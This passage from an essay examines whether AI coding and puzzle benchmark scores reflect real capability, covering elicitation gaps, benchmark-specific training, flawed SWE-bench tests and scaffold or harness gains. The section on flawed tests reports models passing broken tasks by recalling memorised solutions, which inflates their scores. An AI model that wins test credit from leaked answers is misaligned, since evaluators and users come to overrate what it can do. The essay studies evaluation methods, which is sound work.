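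METR does not treat the rejected patches as evidence of a limit on the agents' ability. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. Coding scores can therefore overstate how much finished work agents produce, even while the agents have an elicitation gap. Giving the agents the reviewers' comments and letting them resubmit would show how large that gap is.

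### Training for one benchmark

A coding score can also be high because developers trained a model for that benchmark. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models that other teams had trained to repair software, including four from the earlier table of training gains. The training had raised their SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points. In the new tests, the models had to write a missing function, finish a half-written one or repair a broken one in Django, which supplies 46% of that benchmark's tasks. They also attempted LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

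Across the 28 comparisons with the original models, scores rose in 10 and fell in 18. Six of the seven models improved at writing missing functions, by 0.3 to 4.7 points, but six got worse at finishing functions and six at repairs. Two of the models sometimes ignored the required answer format. Without them, there are 9 gains and 11 losses, about what we would expect if there were no effect. The evidence against a general improvement is therefore much stronger than the evidence for harm.

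Part of the decline could be an elicitation problem. The other teams had trained these models to explore a project with tools over many steps, but Shibaev's team asked for a single answer without a scaffold. Retesting the models after a little practice with single answers would show whether they had lost the ability to repair functions or only the habit of answering in one go.

Shibaev and colleagues studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and narrow extra training. The largest developers train on many kinds of work and report gains on many benchmarks, which Shibaev and colleagues accept as stronger evidence of real improvement. Their result gives good reason to doubt that a specialised model's coding score shows what it could do elsewhere, but it is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 codes well only on benchmarks.

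In Scale's experiment, by contrast, the training did carry over. Asking a colleague helps with almost any task, while the steps for producing a SWE-bench repair may not. The choice of what to reward may therefore affect transfer as much as the amount of training does, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

### Flawed tests can push scores up or down

Memorised solutions raise a coding score, but bad tests can lower it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

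- 35.5% had tests that demand details the request leaves open. In one, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the request never mentions, so a correct solution with another name fails.
- 18.8% had tests for features outside the request. One request describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.
- 5.1% had other problems.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be passed honestly, no model could score above about 84% without cheating. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. But some models can pass flawed tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter from Django's release notes that the tests required but the request did not ask for. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce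 parts of some tasks or their solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also rates the benchmark as flawed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict and some requests were vague or misleading, while other tests checked too little and let incomplete work pass.

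The best score had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken ones. Weak tests, memorized solutions or lucky guesses about hidden requirements could explain those passes. Overly strict tests may also have rejected correct solutions from the same model. OpenAI gives no corrected score, so the net effect is unknown. The best models may even code better than their scores suggest, in which case the gap between their performance on the benchmark and on messy tasks would be larger than it looks.

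An evaluator who suspects that a coding score is inflated should repair both the leaked or easy tasks that raise it and the tasks that lower it by failing the model unfairly, then rerun the model, or write new tasks in private. Fixing only one kind of fault would leave the score biased by the other.

### Does the improved score belong to the designer?

When a new scaffold raises a score, some people object that the gain reflects the engineer's skill rather than the model's. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the puzzle benchmark, makes this objection to software built for a particular set of games. It compares models with people who arrive at a testing centre with no training or advice, and people do solve the games that way.

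In one example from the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built while studying a few of the public games. It scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. The model could evidently carry out a good strategy once it had one, but the strategy worked only for some games.

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested the objection in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* by removing the human engineer. In 27 separate runs, a model wrote its own harness for ARC-AGI-3, played five practice games with it and revised it twice. Each version then played 20 other games. The first versions averaged 24.5 on those games, on a scale where the best harnesses built with human guidance reach 100. The two revisions raised the average by 8.4 points on the practice games but only 2.8 on the others (interval −1.4 to 7.4). Some harnesses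 came close to a perfect score, so models can sometimes do this engineering themselves, but they did not reliably learn from experience. They also had only two revisions, far fewer than human engineers normally make.

The usual reply to the objection is that people don't work unaided either. A new event planner gets a booking system, a list of approved caterers and some weeks beside a colleague, and still gets the credit for the event. The objection may also be too broad, because training a model draws on human work as well. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique before developers built it into their models.

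Whether a low score shows a real limit depends on the purpose of the test. A test of how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks should exclude advice written for that test, while an employer or a safety evaluator should allow whatever help the model would get in actual use. Both kinds of test should allow general support, such as letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning.

A fair comparison would give people and agents the same help. For event planning, the evaluator could recruit people with general office experience and test them and the agents under three conditions, using events that nobody involved in the preparation had seen.

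| Condition | What people and agents both receive |
|---|---|
| Unprepared | The task, ordinary office software and someone to answer questions |
| Prepared by others | The same, plus a handbook, special tools and 20 practice events |
| Self-prepared | The practice events only, from which they make their own notes and tools |

Suppose the handbook and tools raise people's scores from 60% to 85% and the agent's from 23% to 50%. Preparation would then help both about equally, so it would be odd to deduct the gain only from the agent's score. If people needed two pages of instructions and the agent needed 50, the difference would be a fair measure of the extra work the designer had done for the agent. The self-prepared condition would show how well each manages without the designer's help.

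As with fine-tuning, testing a much weaker model is a useful check. If the handbook and tools also raised its score to nearly 50%, most of the skill would come from those materials.
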